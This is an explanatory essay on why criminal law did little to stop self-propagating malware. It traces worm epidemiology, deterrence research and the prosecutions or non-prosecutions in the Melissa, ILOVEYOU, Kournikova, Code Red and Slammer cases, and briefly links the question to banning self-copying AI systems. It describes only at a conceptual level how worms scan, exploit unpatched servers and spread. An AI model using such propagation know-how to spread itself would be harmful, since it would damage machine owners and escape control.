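# Why criminal prohibition failed to stop self-propagating malware

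## How worms spread and how punishment is meant to prevent them

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network, usually without any action by the user. Shoch and Hupp, two researchers at Xerox PARC, took the name in 1982 from the "tapeworm" program in a John Brunner novel. Their own worms did harmless maintenance work on the machines they reached. Malicious worms became famous in 1988, when one infected several thousand computers and disrupted communication across the internet.

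Releasing a worm has been a crime in the United States since the 1980s and in most countries since the early 2000s. US courts had already convicted one worm's author, Robert Morris, by 1991. The 1994 law note *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated?* interpreted the Supreme Court's refusal to review his case as a warning to anyone tempted to follow him, but the largest outbreaks came later. Police and prosecutors pursued the authors, while software makers, network operators and computer owners closed the openings that worms used and cleaned up infected machines. How well each effort worked is also relevant to AI, because a ban on systems that copy themselves onto other machines would have to work against many of the same offenders.

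### One infection, from scan to copy

A worm can infect a web server in a dentist's office without anyone there touching a key. Suppose the server's software has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its settings that lets an attacker do what the owner did not allow. An infected computer elsewhere scans for the same software by sending a short message to random internet addresses. When the dentist's server replies, the infected computer sends it an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses the vulnerability, and the server starts to run the attacker's instructions. Those instructions download a full copy of the worm and start it, and the server then begins scanning too.

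A virus, by contrast, copies itself into other files, so how fast it spreads depends on how often people share those files. For this reason, *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, puts the infection rate of a typical worm many orders of magnitude above that of a traditional virus.

The copy on the dentist's server may also connect to a command server, the computer or internet domain through which whoever controls the malware sends orders to infected machines. The dentist's server is then part of a botnet, the set of machines controlled this way. A takedown is an operation that cuts the machines off from their controller or removes the malware from them.

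A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. If the dentist had installed one the day before, the exploit would have failed. Many owners install patches late. The patch gap measures this delay, either as the time between a patch's release and its installation or as the share of machines still unpatched on a given day. Patching is one form of hardening, which means any lasting change that leaves fewer machines open to attack. Other forms include firewalls that are on by default, separation between networks and stronger credentials.

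### Doubling times, and where defenders can interfere

The mathematics of an outbreak comes from epidemiology. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derive it in a few steps. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, and *K* the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per hour at the start. As the outbreak proceeds, more and more of the worm's hits land on machines that already have it, so each copy finds only *K*(1 − *a*) new victims per hour. Multiplying by the share already infected gives the growth rate:

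d*a*/d*t* = *K* · *a* · (1 − *a*)

While *a* is small, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is exponential. The number of infected machines doubles at a fixed interval of about 0.69/*K* hours. An outbreak that begins on one machine needs log₂(*N*) doublings to reach *N* machines, which gives a rule of thumb:

time to reach *N* machines ≈ doubling time × log₂(*N*)

A worm reaches a thousand machines after about ten doublings and a million after about twenty. Later the factor (1 − *a*) falls towards zero, and the curve flattens because few machines are left to infect.

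This is an average, and chance in the first few hours can move a real outbreak well away from it. Moore and colleagues simulated the same worm 100 times. After four hours it had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines on average, but a defender preparing for 95 out of 100 outbreaks had to plan for 80%. The equation also leaves out patching done while the worm spreads.

For a worm that picks targets at random from the 4.3 billion addresses of the older internet addressing scheme, *K* is the number of addresses each copy tries per hour, multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines and divided by 4.3 billion. If 100,000 machines are vulnerable and each copy tries twelve addresses a second, *K* is about one victim per hour, the doubling time is 41 minutes, and the worm reaches 10,000 machines in a little over nine hours. If half the owners had patched beforehand, *K* would halve, the doubling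 time would rise to 83 minutes, and the worm would need more than eighteen hours to reach 10,000 machines. It could never infect more than 50,000. A patch therefore protects the machine it is on and also slows the worm's spread, which gives the owners of unpatched machines more time to act.

Moore and colleagues sort defences into prevention, containment and treatment, each of which acts on a different part of this calculation. Prevention reduces the number of machines a worm can reach and exploit. Containment slows or blocks contact between infected and healthy machines, for instance with a firewall or a filter that discards the worm's traffic. Treatment speeds up removal by disinfecting machines and then closing the flaw so that the worm cannot return. The number of infected machines falls only if owners clean them before they infect, on average, one other machine each.

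They doubted that treatment could meet that standard, because programmers need days to write and test a patch and a fast worm can spread in hours. They also expected vulnerabilities to persist, so prevention alone would not be enough. Containment looked most promising to them, but their simulations showed that it would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all paths across the internet. These findings concern stopping a worm that is already loose, with the tools of 2003. Partial measures still had some value. One proposal they discuss would limit how fast any computer may open connections to machines it has not contacted before. If every computer had such a limit, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly. Growth would still be exponential, but the nine hours in the example would become almost four days, giving people more time to respond.

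### What a threatened punishment is worth

Deterrence prevents crime by making would-be offenders fear punishment. Economic accounts of deterrence assume that offenders weigh costs. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) treats the expected punishment as, to a first approximation, the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is therefore equivalent to an expected fine of $100.

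By this formula, a legislature could double the deterrent by doubling either the chance of conviction or the sentence, and the longer sentence looks cheaper. Stigler objected that if a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, he may as well steal five thousand. Similarly, a worm's author who faced the maximum sentence from the moment of release would have no further legal reason to limit the damage.

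Research also gives little support for long sentences. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews five studies of the threat of prison that he considers convincing. One found that California's third-strike law, with its sentences of 25 years or more, was associated with arrest rates about 20% lower among those exposed to it, at a cost that probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and offending in Florida did not fall measurably at the age of 18, when adult penalties begin. By contrast, crime calls fell by 6% to 13% in a randomised experiment that doubled police patrols at high-crime spots. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment.

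Part of the explanation, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) likewise ranks the perceived certainty of punishment first among influences on behaviour, but reports that researchers regard deterrence as a costly way to improve compliance slightly.

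The certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. Police must catch the offender, a prosecutor must bring charges, a court must convict and a judge must impose a sentence. If a worm's author lives abroad, his country must also be willing to prosecute him or hand him over. If, hypothetically, investigators identify one author in five, governments hand over half of those, and courts convict four-fifths of the ones who arrive, the chance of punishment is 8%, and a ten-year sentence has an expected length of less than ten months. In a safe haven, a country that neither prosecutes nor extradites people who attack computers abroad, the chance of punishment is zero, so the length of the sentence makes no difference.

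Findings about street crime may not carry over to malware. Nagin thinks that police deter crime mainly as sentinels, by being visible where someone might otherwise offend, and a person writing a worm at home sees no police. An episode he cites from occupied Denmark suggests that visibility matters. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud, which a visible police presence does less to deter, changed less.

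*Criminals and Cyber Attacks* (Guitton, 2012) separates hackers who know how investigators trace attacks from those who do not. Better tracing cannot deter hackers who do not understand it. Among those who do, some attack anyway for the challenge or the admiration of their peers. Guitton expects deterrence to work only on the rest, who want to avoid punishment. However, a hacker who understands tracing may instead keep attacking and route his traffic through a country that does not cooperate with foreign police.

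### Other uses of a criminal law

Prison also prevents crime by incapacitation, since a prisoner cannot easily release another worm. This works less well against malware than against burglary, because a worm's copies keep scanning without their author's help after he is arrested. A botnet may become inactive when its operator is imprisoned, but the malware remains on the machines and somebody else may take control of it.

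A criminal law can also express a norm. Zimring (1971), in *Perspectives on Deterrence*, argues that the example of punishment may lead people to regard an act as wrong, so that they refrain without calculating the risk. Hackers have sometimes received a mixed signal. Guitton describes the case of Owen Thor Walker, whom New Zealand police arrested in 2007, at 17, and accused of leading a group that ran a large botnet. Walker faced ten years in prison, but the court ordered him to pay £5,500 and discharged him so that he could work with the police.

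Finally, the law can authorize other people to act against malware. A defender who enters a stranger's computer to delete a worm is technically doing much the same thing as the worm. With a court order, police or a company can seize a command server or, in some countries, remove malware from machines whose owners know nothing about it. The success of such a takedown is due to both legal permission and engineering. It doesn't depend on deterring anyone, and it can work even when nobody has identified the malware's author.

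### Counting worms that nobody wrote

A low arrest rate does not by itself prove that deterrence failed. Zimring defines the deterrent effect of a threat as the total number of threatened acts it prevents, and worms that were never written leave no trace. Suppose 1,000 people are able and inclined to release a worm. The arrest rate is 10% if fear stops 990 of them and police catch one of the other ten, and it is also 10% if fear stops nobody and police catch 100. Nagin rejects arrests per reported crime as a measure of deterrence because it omits every opportunity that somebody passed up as too risky.

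Stopping 99% of equally active burglars would stop about 99% of burglaries, but a worm from one of the ten undeterred authors can still reach every vulnerable machine. The maximum number of machines it can infect does not depend on how many people try to release worms. Strong deterrence could therefore reduce the number of outbreaks without making any of them smaller.

Some would-be worm authors may have given up because of firewalls, so a worm that was never written is not necessarily a success for the law. Stigler includes the cost of committing an offence among the things that determine how many offences occur, and gives the example of banknotes that are harder to counterfeit. Hardening computers similarly makes it harder for a worm to succeed.

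Zimring also collected the mistakes that officials make when they read crime statistics, and several apply to malware. In his "Aunt Jane's Cold Remedy" example, the remedy seems to cure any cold within two weeks because colds last that long anyway. Chicago's fire department used to send a fireman to talk to pupils at schools with many false alarms. The alarms usually decreased afterward, but they also decreased at a randomly chosen group of schools that got no visit. A worm outbreak slows down by itself once the worm has found most of the vulnerable machines, so an arrest or a patch just after the peak will look effective.

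Another of his examples is a prison warden who interviews a thousand men on death row, finds that the threat of punishment deterred none of them, and concludes that deterrence is a myth. The warden has overlooked the people it did deter, who are not on death row. Guitton's evidence on individual hackers has the same weakness, as he partly concedes, because it comes from 46 court cases in France, Germany and Britain and so covers only people the police had caught. He also objects to Png and Wang's 2007 finding that attacks fall after enforcement, because when solved cases and crime rates move in opposite directions, offenders may be responding to the police or the police to offenders.

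Zimring's remedy is to use a baseline or a comparison group. When Britain introduced a new drink-driving law in 1967, road deaths fell at once, and fell more at night, when more drivers are drunk. A general improvement in road safety would not explain that pattern.

Similar patterns would be evidence that law works against worms. New releases should drop soon after an arrest or a new statute, and drop further among people within reach of the police than among people in safe havens, while the number of open machines stays about the same. A botnet that goes quiet on the day its operator is arrested would be evidence of incapacitation. Evidence for defence would be a single worm that spreads slowly or stops where machines have patches and firewalls but keeps spreading where they do not, regardless of who is in custody. Either case has to allow for displacement, in which crime moves to another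 place or method when enforcement rises, so the total falls less than it seems to. Zimring's example is a police patrol that lowers burglary in Manhattan but raises it in the Bronx. Hardening machines can also cause displacement if malware authors abandon worms for another kind of attack.

Staniford and colleagues give early evidence for defence from the Code Red worm of July 2001, which stopped spreading after its first day and resumed on 1 August with the same code. At the start of the second outbreak, each infected machine infected about 0.7 others per hour, down from 1.8 in the first. They inferred from the slower growth that owners had fixed slightly more than half the vulnerable machines in the eleven days between, but they did not count the repairs.

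## Melissa, ILOVEYOU and a missing law, 1999 to 2001

Between March 1999 and February 2001, three worms spread around the world by email, and each time the police had a suspect within a week. An American went to prison, a Dutchman received community service and a Filipino never stood trial. Unlike the worm that scanned its way into the dentist's server, these three could run only after someone opened an attachment. Each then mailed itself to people in the victim's address book, who were likely to trust a message from someone they knew.

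### Melissa: six days to an arrest, three years to a sentence

David L. Smith, a programmer in New Jersey, released Melissa on 26 March 1999. He used a stolen America Online account to post a Word document on the newsgroup alt.sex, promising passcodes to pornographic websites. When a reader opened the document, a macro (a small program stored inside a Word file) lowered Word's security settings and made Outlook, Microsoft's email program, send an infected document to the first 50 addresses in the reader's address book. If one recipient in ten opened it, each infected computer would infect five more. The extra mail overloaded servers, and some organisations shut down their networks. Melissa infected more than one million personal computers in North America, according to the U.S. Department of Justice announcement *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges*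 (1999).

One attempt to trace the author led to the wrong person. Richard Smith of Phar Lap Software linked Melissa to a virus writer called VicodinES through a serial number that Microsoft's software put in documents, Tech Monitor reported. VicodinES had written some of the code, which was not in itself a crime, but had not released the worm. The stolen account was a better lead. Its owner was a civil engineer in Washington state who knew little about computers, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). AOL contacted a New Jersey computer-crime unit on Monday 29 March, and its information led police to David Smith's local internet provider and his telephone number. Police arrested him on Thursday 1 April, six days after the release.

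New Jersey officials first announced charges with a maximum of 40 years in prison. In December 1999 Smith pleaded guilty to one federal count of spreading a virus with intent to cause damage, which carried up to five years, and one state count of computer-related theft, which carried up to ten.

Smith's federal sentence depended mostly on an estimate of the damage. In the U.S. Attorney for the District of New Jersey's *Plea Agreement with David Smith* (1999), both sides accepted a loss of more than $80 million. Federal sentencing guidelines convert the facts of a case into levels, and Smith received 4 for the offence, 2 for planning and 20 for the loss. His guilty plea reduced the total by 3 to 23, which means 46 to 57 months in prison for a person with little or no criminal record. The agreement did not bind the judge, Joseph Greenaway, but he arrived at the same range, so he evidently accepted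 the loss figure.

The $80 million figure was still a rough estimate. A company in Virginia had analysed the damage as part of a survey, and the FBI had asked its field offices to collect reports from victims. The agreement allowed Smith to argue that the figure overstated the seriousness of his offence, and the government to reply that it understated the harm. The Irish Times, in *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months*, gave an estimate of $1.2 billion, fifteen times as much.

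Greenaway sentenced Smith to 20 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002). Greenaway said that a prison term was necessary to deter others. A state judge sentenced Smith to the maximum of ten years, but under the plea agreement that sentence ended when the federal one did.

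By then more than three years had passed since the arrest. In August 2001, The Register's *Justice mysteriously delayed for ‘Melissa’ author* (2001) had reported that Smith was still free on bail and that the prosecutors had gone quiet. The explanation came out in court papers unsealed at the Associated Press's request. Mendoza's *Virus Sender Helped FBI Bust Hackers, Court Records Say* (2003) reported that Smith had begun working for the FBI within weeks of his arrest, using a false identity to talk to hackers around the world. In 2001 he recorded online discussions with Simon Vallor, the Welsh author of the Gokar virus. British police arrested Vallor early the next year, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison. For his help, Smith received a sentence 26 months below the bottom of the guideline range.

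The bargain had mixed effects on deterrence. An informant makes police more likely to catch other offenders, and Nagin's evidence suggests that a higher chance of being caught deters crime more than a longer sentence does. But virus writers did not know about the informant, so he could not deter them, and they saw only that a man who had confessed was still free.

*Smith pleads guilty to Melissa virus* (Lemos, 1999) reported that law enforcement officials and security specialists expected the guilty plea to have a strong chilling effect. Robert Cleary, the chief federal prosecutor, told Lemos that people inclined to white-collar crime "really do balance risk versus reward". ILOVEYOU appeared less than five months after the plea.

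### ILOVEYOU and the search for a statute

On 4 May 2000, people began to receive an attachment called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU. If they opened it, the ILOVEYOU worm overwrote files, stole passwords and sent itself to every contact in their Outlook address book, whereas Melissa had stopped at 50. It infected 45 million machines within a day, according to BBC News' *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*, and the British Parliament shut down its email for several hours.

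Estimates of the cost of ILOVEYOU vary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meeting the Author of the #LoveBug* gives a range of $5.5 billion to $8.7 billion. CBS News, in *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*, reported up to $10 billion without saying who made the estimate. The journalist Geoff White argues in Computer Weekly's *Revealed* that most of the damage came from organisations cutting off their own networks to avoid infection. If he is right, these totals mostly reflect the cost of that crude defence.

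The worm sent the passwords it stole to an email address registered in the Philippines, which helped investigators find its author. They traced the address to two internet providers in Manila, which were helping the police, according to Bickers (2000). Zagaris (2000) reported that a caller-identification device had recorded the telephone number of an apartment. Agents from the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI), the Philippine counterpart of the FBI, raided the apartment on 8 May, four days after the outbreak began. They found telephones and 17 diskettes, but no computer or modem. They arrested one resident, Reonel Ramones, and released him a day later for lack of evidence.

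Attention then turned to Onel de Guzman, the brother of Ramones's girlfriend. His teachers at a Manila computer college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that stole internet passwords, and they noticed that ILOVEYOU did much the same thing. At a press conference on 11 May, de Guzman said he might have released the worm by accident.

The Philippines had no law specifically against computer crime, so the NBI turned to the Access Devices Regulation Act of 1998, which covered credit-card fraud and similar offences. *DOJ to NBI* (Porcalla, 2000) describes a memorandum in which Elmer Bautista, chief state counsel at the justice department, rejected this approach. He reasoned that a card fraudster intends to defraud, whereas a hacker intends to destroy files, and that nothing in the act dealt with hacking. The NBI considered a charge of malicious mischief, which carried a maximum sentence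 of six years. At the end of June it asked prosecutors to charge de Guzman with theft and a violation of the 1998 act.

Prosecutors dismissed all the charges on 21 August, ruling that the 1998 act did not apply to hacking and that the evidence of theft was inadequate. A month later the NBI asked them to reconsider, saying they had overlooked the use of the worm to break into computer systems (The Irish Times, *New attempt to jail love bug man*), but nobody ever stood trial.

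White found de Guzman in 2019, in a phone-repair stall at a Manila shopping mall, and published his confession the following year. De Guzman said he had written ILOVEYOU alone and had wanted other people's passwords because he could not afford internet access. He had sent an earlier version only to people in the Philippines, whose passwords would work where he lived. In spring 2000 he made the program spread by itself, sent it to someone in Singapore and went out drinking. His mother hid his computer equipment after learning that the police were looking for a hacker. He told White he had not expected the worm to reach Europe or the United States.

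The confession weakens Bautista's argument. Using a stolen password to avoid paying for internet access looks more like card fraud than vandalism. The Los Angeles Times, in *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules*, described the 1998 act as covering the fraudulent use of passwords to obtain services, with a penalty of up to 20 years. Reuters' *Suspect Charged in Love Bug Case* (2000) described it more narrowly, focusing on credit cards. A prosecutor who took the broader view might have had a case in 2000, but would have struggled to prove it without de Guzman's computer.

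### Retroactive law and extradition

In June 2000, about six weeks after the outbreak, the Philippine president signed an Electronic Commerce Act that covered hacking. Cutler (2000) reported that the bill had been before Congress for four years, partly because legislators did not understand it. The new law could not be applied to this case because the Philippine constitution, like the American one, forbids retroactive criminal laws. Without such a rule, nobody could know which acts were safe, and a government could punish its opponents for things that had been legal when they did them.

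The rule prevented the courts from making an example of de Guzman. It did not weaken the deterrent on him, because the law did not yet exist on 4 May.

The United States did have a suitable law, the one Smith had pleaded guilty to breaking, but de Guzman was in Manila. Extradition treaties generally require dual criminality, which means that a country hands a person over only for conduct that is a crime, usually a fairly serious one, under both countries' laws. Because the two offences need not have the same name, American prosecutors could have tried to argue that releasing ILOVEYOU was theft or malicious mischief under Philippine law. But Philippine prosecutors had found no charge they could bring themselves, so an American request would have had little chance.

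The Philippines was thus an accidental safe haven. Its police cooperated with the FBI, its internet providers helped, and the NBI wanted a conviction. A careless worm author was likely to be caught, but there was almost no chance of convicting him. New legislation could fix this for future cases, and the Council of Europe was already drafting a treaty that would oblige its members to pass such laws. The first conviction under the Philippine act did not come until September 2005, when a university employee pleaded guilty to hacking government websites.

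The episode also did little to establish that releasing a worm was wrong. The security writer Graham Cluley recalls in *Memories of the Love Bug worm* that many Filipinos treated de Guzman as a hero and the Philippine Star called him a genius. A congressman wanted the government to employ the suspects instead of prosecuting them.

### Anna Kournikova: a test of deterrence

In February 2001 a worm began to arrive in emails that promised a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old from the Dutch town of Sneek, had made it with a free toolkit. In *Why OnTheFly Will Land InTheClink*, the Dutch hacker Gerrie Mansur said that all de Wit had done was "click 5 buttons". Lambers (2001) reported in *Prosecution of Author of “Kournikova” Virus* that the worm infected hundreds of thousands of computers. The Register's *Anna Kournikova virus author stands trial* (2001) gave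 the antivirus company Sophos's estimate of several million.

De Wit gave himself up two days after the outbreak began. The outbreak supported a claim that email users had learned nothing from ILOVEYOU. According to Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova virus author on trial*, De Wit said he had wanted to test that claim.

Mansur and a former US prosecutor expected de Wit to go to jail. Mark Rasch, who had prosecuted Robert Morris, thought too harsh a sentence might make de Wit a martyr and too light a sentence would suggest that hackers could get away with it. Dutch law allowed up to four years in prison, but prosecutors took the case to a police court, which could impose no more than six months. They asked for 240 hours of community service. The court gave him 150 because this was his first offence and the damage seemed limited.

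The FBI sent the court in the Kournikova virus case a letter estimating $166,000 in damage, based on reports from 55 firms, or about $3,000 per firm. The judges dismissed the letter because it lacked detail, according to Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova virus author gets community service*. No court examined the billions of dollars in damage attributed to ILOVEYOU.

De Wit went ahead even though he plainly knew about ILOVEYOU, his own country had a law against what he did, and Smith had pleaded guilty fourteen months earlier. The recent cases were not a clear warning, since Smith had not yet been sentenced and de Guzman had gone free. De Wit also told the court that he had acted "without thinking and without overseeing the consequences", and someone in that state does not weigh the risk of prison.

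De Wit may have surrendered because he feared the law once he did think about it, or simply because he expected the police to find him. The worm contained his nickname, OnTheFly, which was also the name of his website. Smith also gave the FBI de Wit's name and home address, as The Register reported in *Melissa author helped Feds track other virus writers* (2003), but it is unclear whether the FBI had them before de Wit went to the police.

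We can't tell from one undeterred author how many other people gave up the idea, and assuming we can would repeat the mistake of Zimring's prison warden. *Virus Writers*, a paper from the period that a blog reposted in 2009, suggests why any deterrent effect might have been brief. It describes virus writing as a cycle in which authors grow out of the hobby and new ones replace them. To have a lasting effect, an arrest would have to frighten the newcomers as well as the current authors.

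Defences worked little better than the law in these years. Three worms succeeded within two years using nearly the same trick, and many firms could respond only by shutting down their email servers.

### Katyal's five constraints

In *Criminal Law in Cyberspace* (2001), Neal Katyal, a law professor at Georgetown University, used ILOVEYOU as a leading example and put its cost at more than $11 billion. He identified five constraints on crime: legal sanctions, the money it costs to commit an offence, social norms, architecture (the design of the place or system where the crime happens) and physical risk to the offender. Computers can weaken all five. A bank robber needs lookouts, weapons and inside information, may have to share the money with several accomplices, and risks being shot by a guard. De Wit needed a free program and faced no such physical risk.

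Katyal suggested that longer sentences might compensate for crimes that are easier to get away with, but they would have made no difference in Manila. His more original proposal was "cost deterrence", using the law to make crime more expensive to commit. For instance, the government could give internet providers some responsibility for preventing crime, and the police could work more like a fire department, spending more time on warnings and prevention and less on chasing suspects. The Melissa and ILOVEYOU investigations support his emphasis on providers, since their records led to a suspect in both cases.

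His argument makes it harder to credit law and defence separately, because a legal duty can lead a company to improve its security. It also implies that arrests alone would not end easy attacks if software and networks stayed the same. He predicted that offenders would move from the physical world to the internet if they expected less punishment there.

But Katyal did not want to leave the work to private defence. He expected that providers, if liable for what their customers did, would cut off anyone who looked risky, because they earn little from any one customer. He also worried that computer owners who had to protect themselves would put up strong firewalls or stop communicating with systems they did not trust. The internet might then break up into small regions open only to trusted users, and he thought preventing this required strong public policing.

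## Code Red and Slammer, 2001 to 2003

Code Red, in July 2001, and Slammer, in January 2003, spread by scanning the internet for vulnerable servers, so no one had to open an attachment. Each exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Nobody appears to have faced charges over either worm.

### Code Red's two outbreaks

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye announced a flaw in Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server software. An overlong request could spill into neighbouring memory and make the server run an attacker's instructions. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June, according to *Code-Red*, a study of the worm's spread by Moore, Shannon and claffy.

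The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Every copy started its random-number generator from the same value, so they all tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly reached machines that were already infected or immune. A corrected version began spreading at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, with each copy trying about 11 random addresses per second. By midnight it had infected more than 359,000 machines, and at its peak it infected over 2,000 a minute.

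Code Red's author programmed it to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flood the White House website with traffic until the 28th, and then lie dormant. The July outbreak therefore stopped at midnight UTC after the 19th, while the number of infected machines was still rising. The White House avoided the flood by changing its site's IP address.

Code Red existed only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed the worm but not the flaw it exploited. On 19 July other copies were scanning so heavily that they infected many machines while the owners were installing the patch, according to CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms*. The worm began to spread again on 1 August.

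### Counting infections from empty addresses

The figure of 359,000 comes from CAIDA, the Cooperative Association for Internet Data Analysis, a network measurement centre in San Diego. CAIDA was running a network telescope, which monitored a block of almost 17 million internet addresses, 1 in 256 of the total, that ordinary users had little reason to contact. A copy of Code Red trying 11 random addresses per second would hit the block about every 23 seconds. To exclude other traffic, CAIDA counted a machine as infected only after it had sent at least two connection attempts to addresses where no machine existed. It would still have detected most infected machines within a minute or two.

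At 16:30 UTC on 19 July, near the peak, a campus router began to block the worm's traffic before it reached CAIDA's monitor. CAIDA had to use sampled data from the router instead, with a half-hour gap. A more lasting problem was that a telescope counts addresses rather than machines. Many internet providers periodically changed their customers' addresses, so one infected computer could appear under several. Between 2 and 16 August CAIDA saw two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active in the same ten minutes. Conversely, all the computers in an office might share one address and count as one machine.

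Moore and colleagues concluded that address counts are unreliable over periods longer than a day. The July figure covers only 14 hours, so it is more reliable than a count taken over weeks.

The telescope also showed that the number of active infected machines rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the afternoon and evening. Companies don't normally switch off web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many victims were office desktop computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Those users had no reason to look for a patch. The networks with the most infected machines at one time belonged to Microsoft.

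### Patching before and after the announced return

People who followed the news were warned about the second outbreak. Wiser (2001), in *Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC), Microsoft and several security organisations issued a joint warning on 29 July and held a news conference the next day. By late August people had downloaded more than two million copies of the patch, and Wiser thought the campaign had worked.

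Every day from 24 July to 28 August, CAIDA picked 10,000 of the addresses infected on 19 July and checked whether the servers there had the patch. Until the end of July, the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy press coverage. After the worm returned, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%. In *Code Red growth stats*, claffy (2001), a CAIDA researcher who had seen the early data, credited the news coverage with a "slight positive effect". The news conference was only two days before the worm returned, so the survey cannot separate a delayed response to the warning from a response to the worm itself.

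Patching rates also varied by country. By 14 August owners had patched about 66% of the surveyed machines in Britain and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues blamed the low rates on poor communication with non-English-speaking countries.

The second outbreak reached about 275,000 addresses by the end of 1 August, roughly a quarter fewer than the first. The repairs probably had a larger effect than that drop suggests, because the worm had a whole day to spread this time instead of 14 hours. Staniford and colleagues estimated that owners had fixed more than half the vulnerable machines, well above the survey's 32%. The estimates may differ partly because the survey looked for patches, while owners could also protect themselves by switching off the web server or blocking traffic to it.

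The internet kept working, and on 1 August Olavsrud (2001), in *Code Red Worm Squirms Quietly*, found little sign of the predicted meltdown. Some internet providers temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers and notified those whose machines were spreading the worm. But three days later an unrelated worm, CodeRedII, began to use the same flaw. It installed a back door that let outsiders control the machine even after a restart. Rhodes (2001), in *Information Security*, advised victims to erase the hard drive and reinstall everything. CodeRedII's author had programmed it to stop on 1 October.

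### Slammer

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, SQL Server 2000, and MSDE, a smaller version included in many other products. A security researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft on 17 July 2002, and the company released a patch a week later (Panko, 2003, *Slammer*). The worm appeared six months later, shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003.

Slammer's method of finding victims was as simple as Code Red's, but faster. A copy of Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer before it could send itself. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data, so an infected server could send complete copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses per second on average.

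Moore, Paxson and colleagues report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. This is a minimum, because mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator confined each copy to part of the address space, so many copies never tried an address that the researchers were watching. CBS News reported that Internet Security Systems, a security company, counted at least 247,000 infected computers.

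Slammer had no destructive instructions, but its traffic overwhelmed networks. Most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines became unavailable, an emergency call centre near Seattle went back to paper, and most broadband customers in South Korea lost their connections. Panko points out that the damage would have been worse on a working day in Europe or America.

### Hours and minutes against days

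The table applies the doubling rule to both worms, first with the doubling times that CAIDA and its collaborators published and then with the times implied by *K*, the rate at which each copy finds new victims.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| Doublings from one machine | about 18.5 | about 16 |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
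| Time to reach the total | about 11 hours | a little over 2 minutes |
| *K* at the start | 1.8 per hour | 7 per minute |
| Doubling time as 0.69/*K* | 23 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Time to reach the total | about 7 hours | about 1.6 minutes |

The published doubling time for Slammer, 8.5 seconds, seems slightly too long. At seven victims a minute, one copy takes 8.5 seconds to infect one more machine, but the whole population doubles sooner because the new copies start scanning too. Code Red's published 37 minutes may contain the same error, since the infection rate *K* that Staniford and colleagues estimated gives 23 minutes. A constant doubling time ignores the usual slowdown at the end. Slammer's copies also slowed each other by competing for bandwidth, so the worm needed minutes more to reach 90% of its victims.

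No investigation has moved as fast as these worms spread. The Philippine police were quick to raid the apartment in the ILOVEYOU case, but they took four days, long enough for Code Red to complete its growth eight times and Slammer about 2,500 times. Even the NIPC's first advisory on Slammer came 13 hours after the worm appeared, partly because the NIPC did not have the right staff on duty that weekend.

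### Why police had so little to follow

Nobody found out who wrote Code Red or Slammer, and the worms' speed does not explain why. Neither worm sent anything back to anyone, whereas Smith had posted Melissa from a traceable account and de Guzman needed a mailbox to receive the passwords ILOVEYOU stole.

There were some leads on the origin of Code Red. All copies of the first version tried the same list of addresses, so CAIDA could reconstruct it. The first three infected machines CAIDA saw were not on the list, so someone had probably infected them by hand. They appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan, in the Chinese province of Guangdong. Rhodes told Congress that the worm was believed to have started at a university in Guangdong. Some defaced websites carried the message "Hacked by Chinese", but anyone could have written that, and Moore and colleagues found no evidence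 connecting Chinese hackers to the worm.

Investigators may also have missed a lead. Staff at Sandia National Laboratories had seen a similar worm in February and March 2001, and one of them was sure that the same person had written Code Red because it attacked exactly the same addresses. They said they gave the FBI complete logs and a copy of the code but never heard back, according to IT World Canada's *Did the FBI ignore Code Red warning?*. On 30 July the NIPC's director said that the FBI and the Secret Service had no suspects (Jackson, 2001, *G-men hunt for Code Red's source*). An NIPC official told Delio (2001) in August that releasing a worm was "a major offense, not some inconsequential lark". Police never identified the author, according to a later blog post, *code red worm july 13 2001*.

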